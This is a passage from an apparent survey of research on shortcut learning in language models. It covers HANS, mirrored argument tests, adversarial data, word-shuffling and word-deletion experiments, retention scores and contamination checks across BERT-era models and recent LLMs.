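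Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The mirrored test alone doesn't prove this, because a model that related the reason to the warrants but overlooked the negation in the claim would also score 50%. But together with the 71% score from warrants alone, the result makes clue words the more likely explanation. Mirroring also leaves some clues in place. Models trained as well as tested on mirrored data beat chance, which Niven and Kao attribute to patterns that span the claim and the warrant. Feng and colleagues planted clues of this kind in SNLI, where the label can be predicted from the pair of sentences but not from either one alone.

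Mirroring changes the inputs and the labels together, so every item still has a correct answer and a competent model should keep its score. Permuting or randomizing only the labels makes many of the answers wrong. Niven and Kao's test can therefore show which rule a model has already learned, whereas wrong labels in the training data affect which rules it can learn.

### HANS and the word-overlap rules

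Models could also use word matching in NLI, by deciding that a premise entails any hypothesis that reuses the premise's words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set built around three such heuristics, to test whether models do this. Each heuristic in the table is a special case of the one above it. The last two columns give BERT's accuracy, in percent, on items where the heuristic leads to the right answer and on items where it leads to the wrong one.

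| Heuristic | Accept the hypothesis if | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | the premise contains all its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | it is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

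HANS contains 1,000 items generated from each of 30 sentence templates. Its nouns and verbs all go together plausibly, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something odd. The dataset has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%.

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, the dataset it was trained on, but its six HANS scores average about 55%. This average is close to chance because BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, not because it guessed. It scored between 4% and 16% on the non-entailment items, where guessing would score about 50%. The other three models in the study mostly scored below 10% on these items.

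BERT didn't always follow the rules. It was wrong every time the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", but it was right 39% of the time when the hypothesis turned two people who did something together into one acting on the other. It also did better on the constituent items than on the subsequence items, although anything that fits the constituent rule also fits the subsequence rule. So "BERT uses lexical overlap" is a good approximation of what the model does, but not a full description.

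HANS is also harder than MultiNLI for people. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailment items (75%) and non-entailment items (77%), so they did not share BERT's bias toward labeling items as entailment.

A model would pick up the lexical overlap heuristic because the training data mostly supports it. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model can handle these pairs with a second shortcut, treating the missing negation as a sign of contradiction, and still use the overlap heuristic for everything else.

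### Is the model or the training data at fault?

If almost nothing in the training data contradicts a rule, a model may follow that rule even though it is capable of learning the task. To test this, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed taking a model that fails a challenge set, fine-tuning it briefly on a few of the challenge items, and testing it again on both the challenge set and the original benchmark.

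If the model now does well on both, they conclude that the original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, they blame the model. If the original score drops, the two datasets conflict in some way. They tried this on six challenge sets, using two NLI models and two question answering models that predate BERT:

| Challenge set | How it differs from the original data | After fine-tuning on challenge items |
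|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | Gap nearly closes, original score holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | Gap nearly closes, original score holds |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | Little change in either score |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs that involve quantities | Gap closes, original score falls |
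| Adversarial SQuAD | Jia and Liang's added sentences | About 60% of the gap closes, original score falls |

One of the NLI models needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI, to close more than 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation.

A model that recovers quickly may have learned a new shortcut in the challenge items rather than the task. Liu and colleagues found this in the numerical set, where an NLI model seemed to learn arithmetic from 100 examples or fewer. About 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. Three simple rules of this kind score over 80%. On SQuAD, the models could learn to skip the last sentence. A model could also learn to ignore the phrase "and true is true", which would restore its score but leave it just as reliant on word overlap elsewhere.

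McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen ran a larger version of the experiment on HANS. They added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, and BERT scored 100% in all six categories. To check whether it had just memorized the templates, they withheld some of them from training. BERT's accuracy on withheld items like "Probably the artists saw the authors", which doesn't entail "The artists saw the authors", rose from 8% to 84%. But when they withheld the passive sentences that do entail their hypotheses, its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0%. The passive sentences still in the training data were mostly non-entailments, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

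These results make it likely that the training data caused much of the problem. But the original BERT, trained on MultiNLI alone, still used the shortcut of accepting hypotheses because of word overlap, even if it might have learned otherwise from better data.

Models fine-tuned on the same data can learn different shortcuts. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. On HANS items that swap subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

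The difference seems to reflect more than luck on a few items. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that those that do better on the overlap items and those that fail them sit in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of possible weights in which the training error stays low, and a model moving from one basin to another would have to pass through weights that perform worse. Training apparently settles on one of at least two solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well. A challenge-set score from a single run therefore describes only that run, and comparing architectures or training methods requires several runs.

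### Does adversarial training data help?

One remedy is to train on examples that defeat the shortcut. Jia and Liang tried this with BiDAF, adding a raw AddSent sentence to a copy of each training example. The model's F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, with almost no loss on the original questions. But when they changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage, the retrained model scored 39.2%, only slightly above the 34.3% of a model trained without such sentences. It had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) identifies the same two cues and proposes a more varied version of AddSent for training.

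People can produce more varied examples than a fixed procedure. In adversarial data collection, workers try to write questions that a model, answering live, gets wrong. ANLI, an NLI dataset, was built this way. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT and another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar model, with a bonus for each success. The third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. All three worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The researchers then fine-tuned models on equal amounts of adversarial and ordinary data, so differences in the results should come from how the workers wrote the questions.

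Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets than models trained on ordinary questions. RoBERTa, for example, got 21.9% exact match on questions that other workers had written to fool it, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On 12 datasets from other sources, models trained on ordinary questions mostly did better. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions written to fool it. On a set of biomedical questions, it got 35.1% exact match with ordinary data and 23.5% with the questions that had fooled it.

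The bonus probably explains some of this. Workers who tried to fool BERT wrote more questions that needed numerical reasoning and fewer about dates and people, apparently because they noticed what BERT was bad at. Their questions are therefore a lopsided sample of what people ask. DROP, one of the 12 outside datasets, fits this explanation. It requires numerical reasoning, its creators also collected it adversarially, and RoBERTa often did better on it after adversarial training. Kaushik and colleagues also found that training on a random sample of the adversarial workers' questions usually worked better than training only on the questions that had fooled the model.

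Training on adversarial data makes models harder to fool in the ways its writers tried. If it had also removed a shortcut, results on the other datasets should have improved too.

### Testing on data from elsewhere

Researchers also commonly test models on data from another source instead of using a challenge set. They reason that a model that relies on quirks of its training data should score lower on a dataset that someone else made for the same task. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether this works for question answering models trained on SQuAD.

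They measured five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each one, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and recorded how much a model's accuracy drops from the first group to the second. This let them rank the models by their average reliance on shortcuts. They then ranked the same models by their scores on each of five outside datasets and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is

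τ = (pairs of models ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half of the pairs, as expected by chance. For NaturalQuestions, a dataset of real search queries, τ was 0.09, so the rankings agreed on about 55% of pairs. For SearchQA, it was 0.25, or about 63% of pairs. For plain SQuAD scores, it was much higher at 0.70, or 85%, although the comparison somewhat favors SQuAD because the researchers measured the shortcuts on SQuAD questions. Three other outside datasets, TriviaQA, NewsQA and AdversarialQA, had a τ at least as high as SQuAD's.

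One reason for such failures is that datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA or SearchQA, it relied on the SQuAD shortcuts about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD. A model can therefore use the same shortcut on a new dataset and still score well. Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, since TriviaQA was also one of the best datasets for exposing shortcuts. The researchers suspect that NaturalQuestions and SearchQA mostly measure how well a model handles their unusual formatting.

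A good score on outside data is thus weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts, unless someone has checked that the shortcuts fail there. HANS and the mirrored arguments avoid this problem because each was designed to test for a shortcut chosen in advance.

### Distractors and close variants for current models

For large language models, the closest equivalent of AddSent is adding an irrelevant sentence to a math problem. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example from Shi and colleagues (2023). In the original problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The altered problem adds that 20 years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. The answer is still 24, but a model that had solved the original problem got the altered one wrong.

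Such additions can be clumsy. This one makes Claire's father 12 years old two years before her birth. *DAGGER* (2026) describes a more careful method for problems in Bangla. A language model proposes extra sentences about people and things already in the problem, and where to insert them, but may not rewrite the original text. The solution stays the same, and the new sentences are harder to recognize as additions.

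School problems usually contain only the numbers needed to solve them, so "use every number" is a plausible shortcut. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports a conversation in which OpenAI's o3 tried to work the numbers from an added sentence into its solution. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), which uses problems for grades 6 to 8, two distractors lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

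The average accuracy of newer models is much steadier. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with irrelevant context at several levels of reasoning effort. The largest change in average accuracy was a drop of 2.1 points, for GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, the change was never more than 0.6 points. But an average can hide changes in individual answers. If irrelevant text turns five right answers in a hundred into wrong ones and five wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same even though a tenth of the answers have changed.

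Models without that extra training can still be easy to distract. The developers tested *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model at the pretraining stage, on factual questions asked alone and alongside documents that didn't contain the answer. The documents lowered scores by 30–40%, but by 10% after the model was trained on questions with irrelevant context. As with AddSent, the model may have learned to look for relevant text, or only to discount documents in that format.

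Shortcuts may also depend on a sentence's structure rather than its words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) studies spurious links between syntax and domain. A model with such a shortcut might treat any question built like a typical geography question as one about geography. A challenge set for this shortcut would need to pair familiar sentence patterns with unfamiliar content.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test, with 136 families of four prompts each. Each family has one easy task, such as counting objects in a picture or rearranging letters, and three variants that change the names, order or layout but keep the same logic. The researchers gave each prompt to 18 models six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required four correct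 tries on each of the four prompts in a family.

To calculate this stricter score, they take the number of correct answers *c* out of six for each prompt and work out the chance that four tries picked from the six are all correct:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4).

They then multiply the results for the four prompts in the family. With six correct answers, a prompt's value is 1. With five, it is 5/15, so one wrong answer in 24 tries cuts the family's score to a third. Some of the fall from 97% to 86% therefore comes from the scoring method. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time. The actual score is higher because the errors cluster on particular prompts. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but had little trouble with the other three.

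Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed, so the results don't measure how often current models fail on simple tasks in general. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original prompts right, even after the researchers had dropped every prompt that fewer than three out of four people could solve. The best models score higher than that on a single try.

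Most of the errors look like failures of visual perception rather than shortcuts. The researchers had another model classify the wrong answers, and it put 73% in that category, which includes miscounting objects and misjudging a direction. In another 8%, the tested model had accepted a false premise or answered a more familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after the prompt had changed its key condition. The riddle errors fit the definition of a shortcut best, because a remembered solution works only while the riddle keeps its usual form.

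## Removing or scrambling the words, at test time and in training

Adversarial sentences and challenge sets leave the task intact, but some researchers instead remove or scramble words until a reader could hardly do the task, without changing the labels. If a model keeps part of its score, that part must come from something that survived the damage, which could be an artifact, real evidence, or knowledge from pretraining.

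### Shuffled and swapped sentences

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested models fine-tuned on normal sentences from MultiNLI (MNLI) on pairs with the words of both sentences shuffled at random. The hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". RoBERTa still answered that the premise, also shuffled, entailed it. The researchers shuffled each pair 100 times, and for 98.7% of the MNLI examples the model gave the right label to at least one shuffled version.

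That figure is less striking than it looks, because a model that picked one of three labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. It is more useful to know how often RoBERTa was right, which was on average 70.7% of the shuffles for pairs it had labeled correctly in their normal form. Including the other pairs, its accuracy on shuffled text works out to about 67%, compared with 90.6% on normal text. A model that used only which words occur would have been equally accurate on both, so RoBERTa uses word order, but it can often get the right label without it.

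Two NLI experts labeled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. The researchers had picked only pairs that RoBERTa had labeled correctly, so these scores can't be compared directly with the model's. Still, the better expert scored far above chance, so shuffling doesn't remove everything a careful reader can use. Gupta and colleagues, who also used harsher kinds of damage, found that crowd workers got 35% right, compared with 77% on the original pairs.

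Gupta and colleagues also reversed the experiment, fine-tuning RoBERTa only on shuffled examples and testing it on normal ones. It scored 84.6% on MNLI, compared with 87.3% after normal training, and they concluded that such models don't use the kind of evidence a person would. This result supports that conclusion less directly than a test on shuffled text would, because RoBERTa had been pretrained on a great deal of normal text and the test sentences were in normal order. In tasks with two texts, the researchers generally altered only one, so the model probably also saw intact premises during fine-tuning. It could have learned what the three labels mean from the shuffled examples, then applied that to normal sentences using what it had learned about English in pretraining.

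In *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) swapped the premise with the hypothesis and left each sentence intact. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, but entailment usually holds in only one direction. They assume that most neutral pairs stay neutral after the swap, although they give a counterexample: "I bought books" doesn't entail "I bought 5 books", but the second sentence entails the first.

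They trained five NLI models on MNLI several times, swapping 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the contradiction and neutral pairs, and tested each version on a set of challenge items. To measure robustness, they divided each score by the score without swapping, squared the ratio's difference from 1, and added up the results. A smaller sum, which they call the deviation, is meant to indicate a more robust model. ESIM's accuracy on word-overlap items fell from 57% without swapping to 38% with full swapping, while DGA's fell from 52% to 50%.

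Wang and colleagues point out that a model that guesses at random would look robust by this measure too. The measure also counts improvements as instability, and one model got better at antonyms after some of the pairs were swapped. Swapping can itself create a new artifact. MNLI's premises tend to be longer than its hypotheses, so once all the contradiction and neutral pairs are swapped and the entailment pairs are not, a longer first sentence is a sign of entailment. A model might do worse on the challenge items because it learned this new clue, whether or not it relied on the old ones.

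### Damaging the test data, the training data or both

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed whole classes of words, such as all nouns, from MNLI. They compared removing them from only the test data, only the training data, and both. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. With both sets intact, BERT scored 83.7%.

| Damaged data | Nouns removed | Only nouns and verbs kept | What a high score can show |
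|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 69.8 | 52.9 | The trained model uses something that survived the damage |
| Training only | 80.7 | 71.1 | Damaged examples and pretraining together are enough to learn a rule that works on normal text |
| Both | 73.4 | 61.3 | The damaged text still contains learnable information about the labels |

Damaging only the training data had the smallest effect and is the weakest evidence of a shortcut. BERT had already learned about nouns in pretraining, when it was trained to fill in missing words, and the test sentences still contain them. Talman and colleagues suggest that this explains the small effect. When they trained BERT on the normal data together with eight damaged copies, its accuracy rose slightly, to 84.1%. They think the missing words acted as regularization, making training harder in a way that reduces overfitting.

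Damaging only the test data reveals more about the rule a model has already learned. But a model can also lose accuracy because text without nouns is unlike anything it saw in fine-tuning. BERT's score on test sentences without nouns rose from 69.8% to 73.4% when its training sentences lacked nouns too. Talman and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT relied even more on artifacts, but it may just have got used to the format.

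The third condition works like a partial-input baseline. BERT can learn to label 73% of the pairs correctly without seeing a noun, so the remaining words must contain a lot of information about the labels. Some of that information is legitimate. BERT labeled the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a" a contradiction, and a person might do the same, because "not all" conflicts with "every" whatever the missing nouns were. But a score on damaged text also counts correct answers that are harder to defend, such as entailment for "The, or Where the?" and "The of saving".

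For comparison, Talman and colleagues used ANLI, an adversarially collected dataset. Its writers received a passage and a target label for each hypothesis, and tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the second and third. A hypothesis that contained an obvious clue to its label would probably not have fooled the model, so ANLI should have fewer of them. When the researchers removed the nouns from the test data, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 43.7% on the first round, from 48.9% to 36.0% on the second, and from 44.4% to 32.4%, about chance, on the third.

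They conclude that ANLI is the better benchmark. The result fits that conclusion, but a larger drop can also mean that a dataset's questions depend more on the removed words.

### Retention and answer bias

A drop of 14 points is hard to compare with one of 30 if the models started from different scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who repeated these experiments with large language models, therefore report the share of above-chance performance that survives. With *c* for the chance score, retention is

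R = 100 × (perturbed score − c) / (clean score − c).

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on normal MNLI data, scores 87.8% on normal test pairs and 72.8% on pairs without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so

R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72.

The model keeps 72% of its advantage over guessing. An R of 100 means no loss, 0 means the score fell to chance, and a negative value means it fell below chance. R becomes unstable when the clean score is close to chance, because the denominator is then small.

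The eight language models in the study had no fine-tuning on the task. Each received a premise, a hypothesis and an instruction to answer with one word. Models used this way tend to repeat one answer when the text is damaged, a problem that fine-tuned models have to a lesser degree. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, up from 52% of the normal pairs. Its accuracy fell partly for that reason, even where its scores for the three answers still contained information about the right one.

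Centered accuracy corrects for this. For each kind of damage, the researchers subtract each answer's average score across all items from its score on each item, then choose the answer with the highest result. Suppose a model's average log-probabilities are −0.3 for neutral, −1.8 for entailment and −2.4 for contradiction. On one item it gives −0.6, −1.0 and −2.5, so the raw answer is neutral. After subtraction the scores are −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, so the centered answer is entailment, because the model rated entailment much higher than it usually does. The correction doesn't use the right answers. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, R on MNLI without nouns is 22% from raw accuracy and 49% from centered accuracy.

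### The gap between MNLI and ANLI

The next table shows accuracy on normal text and retention after nouns are removed, both in percent. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds. Retention is calculated from raw accuracy for RoBERTa, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, and from centered accuracy for the other models.

| Model | MNLI, normal | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, normal | ANLI, R without nouns |
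|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

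Every model that answers directly, from a fine-tuned 2019 model to much larger models never trained on the task, keeps between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and between 14% and 29% on ANLI. Size also makes little difference. The two OLMo models share pretraining data, and the larger one retains only two points more on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the gap between MNLI and ANLI comes from the datasets.

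Grok 4.7, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, is the exception. It retains nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI, 38% compared with 43%. Perhaps reasoning lets a model reconstruct the missing nouns, but the evidence comes from one model, tested on 400 items per task and scored on raw answers. The researchers leave open whether reasoning models in general behave this way.

Results for other word classes suggest that artifacts are only part of the difference between the datasets. With numerals removed, the open-weight models retain 96–98% on MNLI but only 65–71% on ANLI. ANLI's hypotheses apparently often depend on a date or a quantity, and a model that does the task properly should fail without it. Removing adverbs hurts the same models more on MNLI, where they retain 73–77%, than on ANLI, where they retain 82–84%. Part-of-speech taggers usually count "not" and "never" as adverbs,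 so the larger drop on MNLI may come from removing its best-known clues.

### Memory or shortcuts?

Language models may do well on damaged MNLI pairs for another reason. The benchmark has been online for years, and a model that saw its items in pretraining might recognize them even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for such contamination in three ways:

- **Missing words.** They hid one content word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. At first it was right up to 70% of the time, but often because the word also appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, it got 29% right on MNLI and between 27% and 34% on the three rounds of ANLI.
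- **Unlikely words.** If a model finds even the rarest words of a text fairly predictable, it may have seen the text before. By this measure OLMo 3 32B was most familiar with the first two rounds of ANLI, probably because it had read the Wikipedia passages that they use.
- **Exact matches.** The OLMo developers publish their pretraining data, so the researchers could search an earlier version of it for sequences of 13 words. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% of MNLI's. Long hypotheses were rare in the data for both benchmarks, at 1–4%.

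Models cope much worse with damaged ANLI than with damaged MNLI, even though they have seen more of ANLI's text. If memory explained the results, they should cope better with ANLI. The researchers also compared items whose premises they had found with items whose premises they hadn't, making 80 comparisons across models, datasets and types of damage. Seven comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance. The average difference was less than a point.

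This is good evidence that having seen the premises doesn't help. It is weaker evidence about memorization of whole items, because too few hypotheses appeared in the data to test that separately, and the search would miss paraphrased or reformatted copies. For the models with secret training data, only indirect checks are possible.

To test the shortcut explanation, the researchers used a hypothesis-only classifier to split the MNLI items into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If models use clues in the hypothesis, their scores should fall less on the easy items, as long as the changes to the text leave those clues intact. OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were missing, 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled, and 18.1 points less when the premise was missing. The smaller OLMo and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same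 pattern.

The other five models didn't show it consistently. GPT-4o actually lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were removed. On MNLI itself, then, the results directly support the shortcut explanation for three of the eight language models. The rest may use clues that the classifier missed, such as word overlap, or they may have memorized some of the items.

### New items with and without clues

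The researchers therefore made 368 items that none of the models could have seen, using premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. For most of these premises, two language models outside the test wrote hypotheses in two styles. For one style, they followed MNLI's instructions to its writers and saw examples from its training data. For the other, their instructions ruled out well-known clues such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labeled the pairs without seeing the intended labels. The researchers kept a pair only if everyone who labeled it chose the intended label and nobody flagged it as faulty. This left 168 items in MNLI style and 148 written under the instructions that ruled out clues. The other 52 items pair a sentence from a new Wikipedia article with its later revision.

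The styles differed as planned. The hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI got 65.5% right on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the clue-free items. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the clue-free ones. The table shows the percentage that the language models retained.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, clue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, clue-free |
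|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

Without nouns, all eight models retained more on the MNLI-style items, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so by only four points. Memory can't explain this, because the items are new. Within the MNLI-style set, the models also lost 11 to 28 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones, and the difference was statistically significant for seven of the eight. The models that had not shown this pattern on MNLI itself also showed it here.

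When only nouns and verbs remain, the order reverses for all seven models tested. Removing the nouns takes away most of what a sentence is about but leaves words such as "not", "no" and "never", which a model can still use as signs of contradiction. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes those words, so the MNLI-style items lose their clues, but it leaves much of the subject matter, so the clue-free items keep more of the words their answers depend on.

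The reversal shows that the answers to MNLI-style items depend on small words, but that dependence isn't always a shortcut. Take the premise "The bridge opened in May" and the hypothesis "The bridge did not open". With only nouns and verbs left, the hypothesis becomes "bridge did open", which the premise appears to entail, so a competent reader would get the answer wrong too. The results without a premise are better evidence of a shortcut, because "not" in a lone hypothesis gives no logical reason to choose contradiction.

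The models scored between 93% and 98% on the undamaged clue-free items, so they can draw these inferences without the usual clues, even though they use such clues when other information is missing. A model can score well on a benchmark with artifacts by either method, so finding shortcuts in the benchmark doesn't prove that the model can't draw the inferences.

The scores are limited evidence of ability. The new items are easy, because the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed, and most had a single volunteer label. The two styles also differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, and the clue-free items still seem to contain some clues, given the classifier's score of 41.9%.

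High retention doesn't require a shortcut either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran six models on the yes/no questions in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence. A classifier that read only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer. Yet five of the models, which were also tested on MNLI, retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence, probably because they already knew the biology. On MNLI without premises, they retained 26–51%. For this comparison, the researchers measured how well the models' scores separated the answers, since a bias toward "yes" would have lowered accuracy.

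### Shuffled text still contains word order

To interpret any of these tests, researchers have to know what information the damage removed, and they can easily get this wrong with shuffling. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence in random order, then fine-tuned it on normal text. It scored 82.6% on MNLI, compared with 86.1% after normal pretraining. They conclude that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together.

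R is about 93% by the usual formula, but chance is a low baseline here, since a model with no pretraining got 65.7% after fine-tuning. Normal pretraining added 20.4 points to that score, and shuffled pretraining added 16.9, or about 83% as much.

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022), Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues examined the same models and found that the one trained on shuffled text had learned something about word order. They froze each model, took its internal representations of two words from a normal sentence, and trained a simple classifier to predict which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 72% of the time for the shuffled model, 80% for the normal one, and 50%, or chance, for a model that had no way to represent positions.

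They traced this to three leaks:

- **Word pieces.** RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, so "unbreakable" might become "un", "break" and "able". The earlier researchers had shuffled the text before this step, which left the pieces of each word in their proper order. The model could learn from them that neighboring positions belong together.
- **Short sentences.** The shuffling moved every word to a new position. In a three-word sentence A B C, the only possible results are B C A and C A B, and each keeps two neighbors together in the right order.
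- **Sentence length.** Some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, and late positions exist only in long sentences. Words and positions are therefore related even after a perfect shuffle. When Abdou and colleagues drew words at random from the whole corpus, the position signal disappeared. When they drew them from separate lists for short and long sentences, it came back.

The effect of shuffling also depended on the benchmark. On GLUE, a collection of tasks that includes MNLI, the shuffled model averaged 3.3 points below the normal one, excluding one task with erratic results. On six other tasks, the average gap was 8.1 points. One of these, WinoGrande, uses sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", and the model has to work out who "he" is. Both names fit equally well, so the answer depends on who explained the theory to whom, which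 English expresses through word order. The normal model scored 62.9% and the shuffled one 55.7%. Chance is 50%, so R is only 44%.

The loss on MNLI is therefore small for at least two reasons besides the one Sinha and colleagues proposed. The shuffled text still contained some word order, and word order is rarely needed to solve MNLI examples.

### Training a model to be unsure

Both studies of shuffled NLI sentences tried to train models not to give confident answers to meaningless text, a possible symptom of shortcuts. During fine-tuning, the model still learns the right answers to normal examples, but it also learns to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers when given damaged copies. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the share of MNLI examples with at least one shuffle that the model labeled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal pairs stayed at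 about 91%.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, checked whether a model trained this way also works better on other data. They used BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD, with four kinds of damage: deleting words such as "the" and "of", deleting the question, shuffling the words within each sentence, and shuffling the sentences of the passage. The quantity that training minimizes is

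L = L_ce − Σ λ_σ H(Y | X_σ).

L_ce is the usual penalty for wrong answers on normal examples. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's answers to inputs with damage of type σ, and λ_σ sets how much that type counts. Because H is subtracted, training rewards uncertainty on damaged inputs.

Training on one kind of damage often didn't carry over to another. BERT learned to be as unsure as possible when the question was missing (entropy 11.9) but stayed confident when the small words were missing (entropy 3.7). Training on all four kinds at once made RoBERTa maximally unsure on each, and BERT on all but shuffled sentences. Neither model lost accuracy on normal SQuAD questions.

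This training did not improve the models' results on the other tests. On Jia and Liang's adversarial sentences, BERT's F1 was 50.7% after training on all four kinds of damage and 50.8% without it, while RoBERTa's was 61.9% with the training and 62.6% without. On five question answering datasets from other sources, BERT's scores changed little or fell slightly. RoBERTa's fell sharply on two of them, from 61.8% to 25.3% on NaturalQuestions and from 30.7% to 14.4% on SearchQA.

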